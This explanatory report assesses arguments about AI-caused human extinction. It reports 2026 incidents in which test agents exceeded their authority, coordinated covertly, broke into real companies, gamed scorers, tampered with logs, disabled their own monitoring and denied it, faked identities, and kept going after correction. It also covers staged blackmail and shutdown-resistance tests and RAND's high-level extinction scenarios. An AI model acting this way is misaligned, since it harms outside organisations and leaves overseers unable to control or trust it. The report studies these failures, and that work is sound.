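People might survive under such a system without being free. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, describes a future in which a superintelligence looks after people well but allows them only a fixed share of resources. By the definitions used here, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups extinction and permanent disempowerment as one "extinction doctrine", which makes it easy to overlook how many people expect only disempowerment. The step from takeover to everyone's death rests on argument alone and is the least secure of the five steps.

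### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a single decisive leap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because laboratory inventions have to be turned into useful products and people then have to change their habits and institutions to use them. Hospitals and power companies adopt new systems especially slowly, partly because regulators make them prove that the systems are safe.

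Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People are powerful mainly because of their tools and institutions, and they will have AI tools as well. On this view, people can keep control without solving alignment perfectly by limiting what each system can access, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs, as engineers already do with dangerous machinery. A system that took instructions as literally as the one in the paper-clip story would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

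Narayanan and Kapoor's view is probably the best alternative to Yudkowsky and Soares's, because it explains why capable AI could exist for years without a catastrophe. It has two weaknesses. First, a system that behaved well in minor jobs in order to get important ones would pass the test that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Second, slow adoption by hospitals doesn't slow an AI company that uses its newest system on its own computers. If AI can speed up AI research, the dangerous stage could come before the rest of the economy has adopted these systems.

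Narayanan and Kapoor hold a view similar to what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, which predicts that AI will take over many human tasks without ending civilization. They are more doubtful than many of the doctrine's supporters that this will happen quickly. Their expectation of slow change is also a forecast that could be wrong, since companies can give an AI agent access to their systems much faster than they could rewire a factory.

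### Distraction, human frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues examine three popular arguments against worrying about extinction caused by AI and find all three inadequate. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, but they set out each argument in explicit steps that readers can check.

Thorstad, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and a *Nature* editorial have made the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for it. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the reverse of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist, for example when researchers choose which safety measures to study,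 so the argument may hold for particular budgets. But it has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone, because a warning can be distracting and still be true.

The argument from human frailty holds that AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor foresight, so correcting those failings would be enough. Much of this is true, because better regulation and more careful companies would reduce many risks at once. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the argument becomes trivial. Advising someone who is building a superintelligence to avoid recklessness is useful only if they know which actions are reckless, and finding that out requires studying the extreme scenarios that the argument is used to dismiss.

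The argument most relevant to extinction is the checkpoints argument, which holds that people would have many chances to prevent catastrophe, from deciding not to build a superintelligence to switching it off. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt suggested in 2016 that people would notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse. Swoboda and colleagues say that checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are close to worthless, because it could copy itself elsewhere or make itself too important to switch off. But they assume a system that excels at nearly everything. Cutting the power or withholding chips might work well against an AI with uneven abilities.

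They think a decision not to build a superintelligence is more promising, but doubt that people could recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined. Prothom Alo reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, and that Anthropic's chief executive was among more than 1,000 tech employees who asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. But in the same year Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would overtake it. So companies can pause development, but nobody has shown that all of them would stop for long.

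### Whether anyone can test the claim

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to work on safety at OpenAI. In the CNN report republished by Scripps News, she said that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they end up resembling religious arguments. Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He accepts them in conversation but wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone writes laws.

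Critics complain that nobody says how AI would kill everyone and that nobody can test whether it would. Russell's remark that chimpanzees couldn't list the ways humans might wipe them out is a reasonable answer to the first complaint. Similarly, someone playing Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But people are sure about Stockfish because it has beaten strong players many times, and no superintelligence has such a record. Russell's remark doesn't answer the complaint about testing, and he stresses that his fears don't concern current systems.

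*AI 2027*, a scenario that Larsen and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes in specific steps how a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research and by March 2027 has systems that program better than the best engineers. Later that year, its staff find signs that their newest system is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, it decides to continue, and the AI systems make themselves indispensable, build an economy run by robots, and in 2030 kill everyone with engineered pathogens. In the other ending, the company returns to a design that people can supervise, and humanity survives.

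A scenario this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and is less likely to come true than the general claim it illustrates. Its advantage is that its dates allow some of its predictions to be checked. If no AI programs at that level by the end of 2027, the scenario will have been wrong about speed. But even if every prediction up to that point comes true, the second half, in which AI kills people, will remain untested.

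Barnett and colleagues make the complaint about testing more precisely than Khlaaf does. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, rather than an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, and call the claim "functionally unfalsifiable" without such a theory. This is a fair demand, and parts of the argument can meet it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom in their values or in what they thought AI could already do. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and evidence could change their opinions on both.

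These are some observations that would help:

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People can build a superintelligence | AI systems design better successors at a rising rate with no more chips or staff | Progress slows even though AI does most of the research |
| Training doesn't reliably fix goals | Harmful aims that nobody planted appear, and return after developers train them away | Researchers read a system's aims from its internal workings and correctly predict what it does in unfamiliar situations |
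| Most goals favour resources and survival | More capable agents resist shutdown more often, across unrelated tasks and without prompting | Capable agents on long projects accept shutdown when they could easily avoid it |
| A superintelligence would win | In realistic exercises, AI systems defeat human teams that have AI tools and control the physical supplies | Human teams with weaker AI keep containing stronger systems |
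| Everyone would die | Systems that win simulated conflicts go on to remove people who are no threat | Systems with unintended goals still spare people when it costs them something |

MIRI would discount several of the entries in the right-hand column, since a system that knew it was being tested might behave well in order to pass. That is a reasonable objection, but if good behaviour in tests can't count against the theory, bad behaviour shouldn't count heavily in its favour, because a system clever enough to be dangerous would have hidden it. Reading a system's aims from its internal workings would avoid this problem, because it doesn't rely on how the system chooses to act. Neel Nanda, who leads that kind of research at Google DeepMind, said in 2024 that it was ridiculous to treat the progress so far as proof that people had the problem under control.

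## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without authorization

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each discovered that AI agents in their tests had attacked real organizations or people over the internet without being told to. There are no reports of physical injuries, but the incidents are the best real-world evidence so far on whether AI systems pursue things their developers didn't intend and whether people notice in time to stop them. Both questions are steps in the argument about human extinction.

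### Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well several models could hack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises. In each one, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some were impossible because the flaw they relied on didn't allow a break-in.

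Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

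The agents divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercises, because the results would help the rest. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

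METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early coverage, including Fortune (2026), had said they wanted the answers to the test. But within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in couldn't have improved any agent's score.

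METR's account is probably better than the early ones because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the models write out before they act. That reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what drives a model, but many agents noted that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorized, then took part anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Some others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the findings, adds that the agents tampered with records of their actions, but that they were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

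OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. A day later, OpenAI connected the tests to the break-in that Hugging Face had already made public.

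Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a similar message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage that agents caused in early July didn't realize its significance. OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for misbehaviour. The company says it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

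METR's investigation was independent but narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed on the questions with them beforehand and could redact the report. They left much of the reading to AI models, which they say are often unreliable. They did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is probably the most important question for a claim about extinction.

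### Three companies that Anthropic's models mistook for a game

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

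The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognized that the company was real, and in all four it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning said that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded from weak evidence that it was still in a simulation.
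- **An unreleased research model** broke into a company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. This description is fair for the third case but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had noticed that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the test setup.

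Anthropic found a fourth case in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) lists similar break-ins reported by Meta and Google. The contractor Irregular also ran the tests in which those break-ins happened, so the three companies' reports aren't independent evidence and may partly reflect how Irregular set up its tests.

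### Fake identities in a British government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave agents a simulated network to break into. It allowed them to use the internet, so this was not an escape. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

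In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The 21% is not a general rate of misbehaviour for Mythos 5, because AISI had disabled the developers' filters and some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. The runs also weren't independent, since most of the 19 actions came from one line of activity and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, isn't a general rate either, because it counts only successful break-ins and depends on how often a model could reach a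 real target. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, but in some runs the agent acted without authorization even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

### Disclosures in October and November

In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, all from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, an agent that was supposed to look up public information got into an organization's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and kept its access even after the changes it had made there were reversed. OpenAI also reported that agents on two ordinary coding jobs had weakened its safety monitoring, and that one of them denied it (ABC Audio,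 *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Some cases look more like confusion than ambition. While making up example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam.

More worryingly, Anthropic's review of the AISI incident, published on 23 October, found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away once the attack had begun, according to the Associated Press. This was so even when Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. The finding seems to describe later re-runs, since AISI ran the original test.

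On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), whereas OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

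### Which links in the chain people have observed

In the table below, "observed" means the incident affected real people or systems, even if the agent was being tested at the time. "Only in tests" means the incident happened in a staged setting and affected nobody outside it.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exceed their authority | Observed | All the incidents above |
| Agents coordinate without permission | Observed | About 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board |
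| Agents affect outsiders | Observed | Break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organizations Claude attacked |
| Agents try to deceive people | Observed | Fake identities in AISI's test |
| People fail to notice for days or months | Observed | OpenAI found some June incidents in September |
| Agents persist after correction or resist shutdown | Only in tests | Anthropic's review of Mythos 5, and staged shutdown experiments |
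| Agents want to harm people | Not observed | The agents were trying to complete tasks or pass tests |
| Agents escape human correction for good | Not observed | People could still end the runs |
| Agents gain power over physical systems | Not observed | The agents reached servers and data |
| Agents kill people on a vast scale | Not observed | |

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that an AI be indifferent to people, so the agents' lack of malice is less reassuring than it sounds. The July agents showed such indifference on a small scale, since Hugging Face mattered to them only as a possible way to pass a test. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had asked them to pursue these goals, which are instrumental goals of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

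But the agents' goals were short-lived. They were trying to pass a particular exercise, and much of the activity against Hugging Face faded when their runs ended. A system that took over a country would have to pursue the same goal for months while people tried to stop it. The notes and accounts that agents left behind narrow this gap slightly, because a later agent could continue where an earlier one stopped.

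They also had few chances to resist people, because for most of the July incident OpenAI hadn't noticed them and wasn't trying to stop them. An incident on 20 September comes closer to testing whether people can stop an agent. California says an agent escaped its isolated environment and OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two hours until people stopped it.

Nothing in these cases comes close to the last two links. California's complaint mentions power grids and hospitals as possible targets, and hacking skills could plausibly be used against them. But breaking into a company that stores datasets doesn't show that an agent could keep control of a power station while its engineers tried to disconnect it.

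### Staged tests of blackmail and shutdown

In staged tests in 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies would blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and Palisade Research found that some models would disable a script meant to shut them down. Critics say such tests provoke the behaviour, for example by leaving the model few other ways to reach its goal. Defenders reply that it is better to discover a dangerous tendency in a test than in real use.

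The AISI case strengthens the defenders' reply, because nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone or invented a scenario to tempt it. AISI says goal-directed deception of this kind had until recently been largely theoretical. The critics still have a point about shutdown, because there is no comparable real case of an agent resisting it.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February, before these incidents became public. It uses "loss of control" to mean scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to the report, current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control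 was.

In its figure of more than 80, California uses "loss of control" for something much milder. An agent that reaches a website it shouldn't, and stops when its run ends, may have been outside its operator's control for an hour, but people can easily regain control. By the February definition, none of the 2026 incidents was a loss of control, and the report's main judgement still stands. Its claim that the relevant abilities were improving looks stronger now, because hundreds of agents organized a break-in over several days, which is a clear example of working autonomously.

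### Early warnings or ordinary security failures

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and AISI says its own incident shows a trend that needs immediate attention. Others blame familiar kinds of carelessness. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*), and security specialists interpret OpenAI's report as evidence of a failure of incident response (IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026)). Both sides have a stake in their interpretation, since "warning shot" makes OpenAI's models sound impressive and Bonta is trying to win a lawsuit against the company.

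Much of the evidence supports the security reading. Anthropic's models used access that had been left open, and OpenAI had not turned on its best monitor. When OpenAI tested its models with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. That is a large improvement from ordinary measures, but it would be less reassuring in a test with tens of thousands of agents, because a single agent set up the July message board and a single agent found the passwords that let the others into Hugging Face.

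Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them tried, or why they continued after reasoning that the attack was unauthorized. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded some of these attempts. Bengio suggests the same mechanism, in which a scorer that misses the cheating rewards it and so makes it more likely. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. I think that is right, and it means the incidents are real evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. They are weak evidence about extinction, because they don't show the later steps that would lead from such behaviour to extinction.

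Better security can contain a model that still tries to break out, so the most useful measure is how often new models try. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave as Mythos 5 did. OpenAI, however, did two months of extra work on the problem and still delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly because of unauthorized behaviour.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. In November OpenAI announced a pilot that lets METR and three other research groups examine its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo Research, one of the four groups, will look for signs that models are hiding bad behaviour, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance. OpenAI can still withhold material.

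## RAND's study of nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering

The agents in the 2026 incidents reached only servers and data. To kill everyone, an AI system would need a physical method that works in every city and village and on every remote island. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American think tank known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The study examines three possible methods, which are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (the intentional manipulation of the climate). The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out the other two methods.

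### The hypothesis and how the team tested it

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would disprove this hypothesis. The team expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and scattered for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

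The RAND researchers defined extinction as the death of every human, so the collapse of civilization didn't count. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether it would try. They also didn't estimate the probability of extinction, so the study isn't evidence that the risk is 10%, 1% or negligible. Vermeer says forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and he doubts that such figures help policymakers.

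The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, since a scenario that would probably kill everyone but leaves some doubt does not refute it. If three people look for a workable method and don't find one, that is reassuring only to the extent that they looked in the right places. Lathrop and Moon did have relevant experience from contributing to a RAND assessment of global catastrophes by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), which followed a 2022 law requiring the US government to study such risks.

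The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* calls the work wargames and "three simulations". Both terms are misleading, because in a wargame people play opposing sides and respond to each other's moves, and a simulation is usually a computer model. Vermeer says that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician analyzed how AI might exploit each threat, and mentions no players or model runs.

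RAND ran exercises with participants for a different report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer also co-wrote. In the exercise scenario, AI has taken control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. The participants wanted faster ways to analyse AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

### How many people would be left

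The world has about 8.3 billion people. If a disaster killed 99.99% of them, one in 10,000 would live:

8,300,000,000 × 0.0001 = 830,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the human population. A disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to leave fewer than that.

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
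| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999% | 830 |

How many people a pathogen reaches matters more than how deadly it is. If a pathogen killed 99.99% of the people it infected, but one person in 100 never caught it, about 820,000 people would recover and another 83 million would avoid infection. Making it deadlier would hardly change the number of survivors. This is why dispersal protects the species so well. In 1918, American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

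Humanity might still die out with 830,000 survivors, depending on where they were and what they had. If they were scattered at random, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who might never find another. Islanders who had avoided the disaster would be better placed, because they would have their families, boats and crops, and the skills to use them. A few hundred settlers founded the Māori population of New Zealand, but they brought their skills and arrived in a country full of game.

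Even a population large enough to recover might fail to do so. Vermeer's team warns, in a passage that The Sociable quotes, that a small and disorganized population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh, however, argues that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if people also failed to learn about the threat and respond to it. For example, survivors of the first wave of a pandemic would know to avoid strangers.

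### Nuclear war

Nine countries together own a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. The RAND team made the generous assumption that an AI could launch all of them, then considered three ways this might kill everyone.

The explosions could not reach everybody. Even if each warhead destroyed 100 square kilometres, which is more than most would, together they would destroy 1.2 million square kilometres, less than 1% of the world's land. Fallout would not kill everyone who was left, because there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The last possibility is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises above the rain clouds and blocks sunlight for years. Vermeer says even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

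Climate scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between Russia and the United States could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and kill more than 5 billion people, most of them by starvation within two years. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a much smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group objected that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large gaps in what scientists know about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

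RAND's conclusion holds whoever is right, because hundreds of millions of people would survive even under Xia's estimate. Charles Bardeen and colleagues have modelled the dinosaurs' extinction with 15 billion tonnes of soot, 100 times Xia's figure, and the ancestors of today's mammals survived that extinction.

An AI would also need human help or carelessness to start the war. The RAND team looked at three routes. A government could deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, with false stories about an enemy's intentions or faked sensor data. Or it could break into the control systems at some future time when safeguards were weak. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, points out that the RAND team treats the second and third routes as serious risks.

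The finding also applies only to today's weapons. According to The Debrief, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, said at a panel that existing arsenals probably could not cause extinction, but that a larger one built for the purpose might. Building it would take years and a nuclear industry far bigger than any country has now.

For other animals, the cold would probably be worse than the explosions or the radiation. Wolves and elk are numerous around the Chernobyl reactor despite the radiation, mainly because people don't live there. But several dark, freezing years would starve large grazing animals and kill tropical species that have never experienced frost. The extinction that killed the dinosaurs eliminated about three-quarters of all species, including nearly every land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms. A nuclear winter with a hundredth as much soot should do less damage. But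 hungry human survivors would hunt many of the remaining animals, and a species confined to one valley could easily disappear.

### Pathogens

To threaten extinction with a disease, an AI would have to obtain or design a pathogen, produce it, turn it into a weapon and spread it around the world. It would then have to find and kill the people in communities that had cut themselves off. Vermeer's team thinks this last task is the main obstacle, because people would certainly isolate themselves once they realized the disease could wipe out humanity.

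The report says the team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk and cannot rule it out. Vermeer uses stronger language in Scientific American, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat and saying that someone probably could design an attack that kills nearly everyone it reaches. The report's wording seems safer, because no known disease both spreads easily between people and kills almost all of them. Rabies, for example, kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, but people hardly ever pass it on. Determining whether anyone could engineer both properties at once would take laboratory evidence, and the RAND analysis contains none. Trials of how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work are relevant only to the earliest steps.

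The AI would also need a way to carry out physical tasks. It could hire or trick people, or use robots that can do many kinds of physical work. The team thinks such robots would have to be common before an AI could do the job alone. Some of the work doesn't require AI, and the team accepts that various human groups might plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future.

A pandemic would also kill the engineers who run power stations and data centres. The RAND team says that the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The AI would then lose its power supply just when it had to start looking for survivors in the Amazon and on Pacific islands. An AI could avoid this problem by waiting until robots could do all the maintenance, but it would have to keep its plan secret until then.

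Most wild species would benefit if a disease killed only humans. The great apes might be an exception, because they catch many human diseases. Respiratory viruses from people have killed wild chimpanzees, and Ebola has killed thousands of gorillas in central Africa. A pathogen designed to kill nearly every human could therefore also drive gorillas extinct.

### Geoengineering

Most geoengineering proposals are meant to cool the planet. Those in RAND's *Manipulating the Climate* range from covering parts of the ocean with white balls to unfurling a giant sheet of mesh between the Earth and the Sun. In the extinction study's scenario, an AI deliberately heats the planet instead.

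Carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause human extinction. Vermeer expects people to survive even much faster global warming than today's by moving, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make other gases that trap far more heat per tonne and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people.

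This is the only scenario that the report calls "a true extinction threat" and says could falsify the team's hypothesis. But the report adds that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about. The scenario might be physically possible for anyone with enough chemical plants, but the hard part is getting the plants to make the gases without being stopped.

Making 300 million tonnes of the gases would be very difficult to hide. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11, a banned industrial gas, because monitoring stations had detected a rise in emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year. Investigators later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Three hundred million tonnes is about 23,000 times that annual increase. An AI might try to stockpile the gases and release them all at once, as The Sociable describes, but a leak of only 0.01% from the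 tanks would release 30,000 tonnes. However, CFC-11 emissions had been rising for about five years before scientists announced it, so detection is not immediate.

People would also have time to react after the release, because the oceans take decades to warm. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that with about 7 °C of global warming, some regions would become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. With 11 or 12 °C, those regions would include most of the places where people live now. The poles would become unliveable only with even more warming, and some people could survive elsewhere in cooled buildings. Governments might also try to counteract the heating with ordinary geoengineering, for example by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. But they would have to continue for as long as the gases lasted, which could be thousands of years.

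For other animals, this is easily the worst of the three scenarios. The closest precedent is the extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, when the oceans warmed by roughly 10 °C and lost more than 80% of their species. People have clothes, buildings and air conditioning, so heat that left them no refuge would kill nearly all other large land animals first. Some deep-sea creatures and heat-loving microbes would probably survive.

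The table below compares the three methods.

| Method | What it would take to kill everyone | What stands in the way | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Far more soot or fallout than today's weapons could produce | The size of existing arsenals | No plausible route |
| Pathogens | A disease that kills nearly everyone, then a search for isolated groups | Isolation, and AI's need for human maintenance | Not ruled out |
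| Geoengineering | A few hundred million tonnes of heat-trapping gases | Hiding the factories and the gases | A true threat, with an unclear role for AI |

The report says a capable adversary might realistically combine the methods. Two disasters that each killed 99% of people would leave 830,000 alive if surviving one didn't affect the odds of surviving the other. The total would probably be higher, because the remote southern islands that suffer least in a nuclear winter are also among the easiest to seal off from a disease. Even so, if the methods are combined, neither has to reach everyone by itself.

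### Four things an AI would need

Whichever method it used, the team concluded, an AI would need all four of the following to succeed:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it is doing.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

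An AI that lacked only the fourth could still kill billions of people.

The first requirement conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people may die as a side effect of whatever a superintelligence is doing. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right for these three methods, since making hundreds of millions of tonnes of a restricted gas or tracking down the last few villages would take deliberate effort. But killing everyone need not be the AI's final goal. An AI would also meet the requirement if it tried to kill everyone only to stop people from building a rival. The RAND team also didn't study a world in which machines already ran most industry, where factories could overheat the planet without any plan to kill people.

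Nothing like today's AI could meet the fourth requirement. Koçak and colleagues found one podcast guest who based an argument on this requirement. He expected superintelligence to arrive before machines that could sustain themselves, so if civilization collapsed, the AI would stop running and some people would survive. This is a good argument for the period between the two, which might last decades or only a few years, depending on progress in robotics. One reader who discussed the study online thinks drones are already good enough to spread a disease. He may be right, but an AI would also need machines that could replace transformers and run chip factories without human help, which is much harder than flying a drone.

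Only the third requirement has much support from real events, and that support is partial. In AISI's test, an agent invented people to try to trick a maintainer into complying, but the maintainer refused.

People could watch for progress on each of the other requirements. The clearest warning would be robots that ran a power station or data centre for months with nobody on site. More specific signs would be governments connecting AI to nuclear command, or chemical plants filling large orders for customers nobody could identify. Pandemic surveillance could catch an unusual outbreak early. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds several abilities that AI would have to improve greatly, including planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut it down. Because the team thinks all four requirements are necessary, a good result on any one of these signs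 would be fairly reassuring. The third requirement is the hardest to monitor, because an AI that was very good at hiding would show fewer signs of it.

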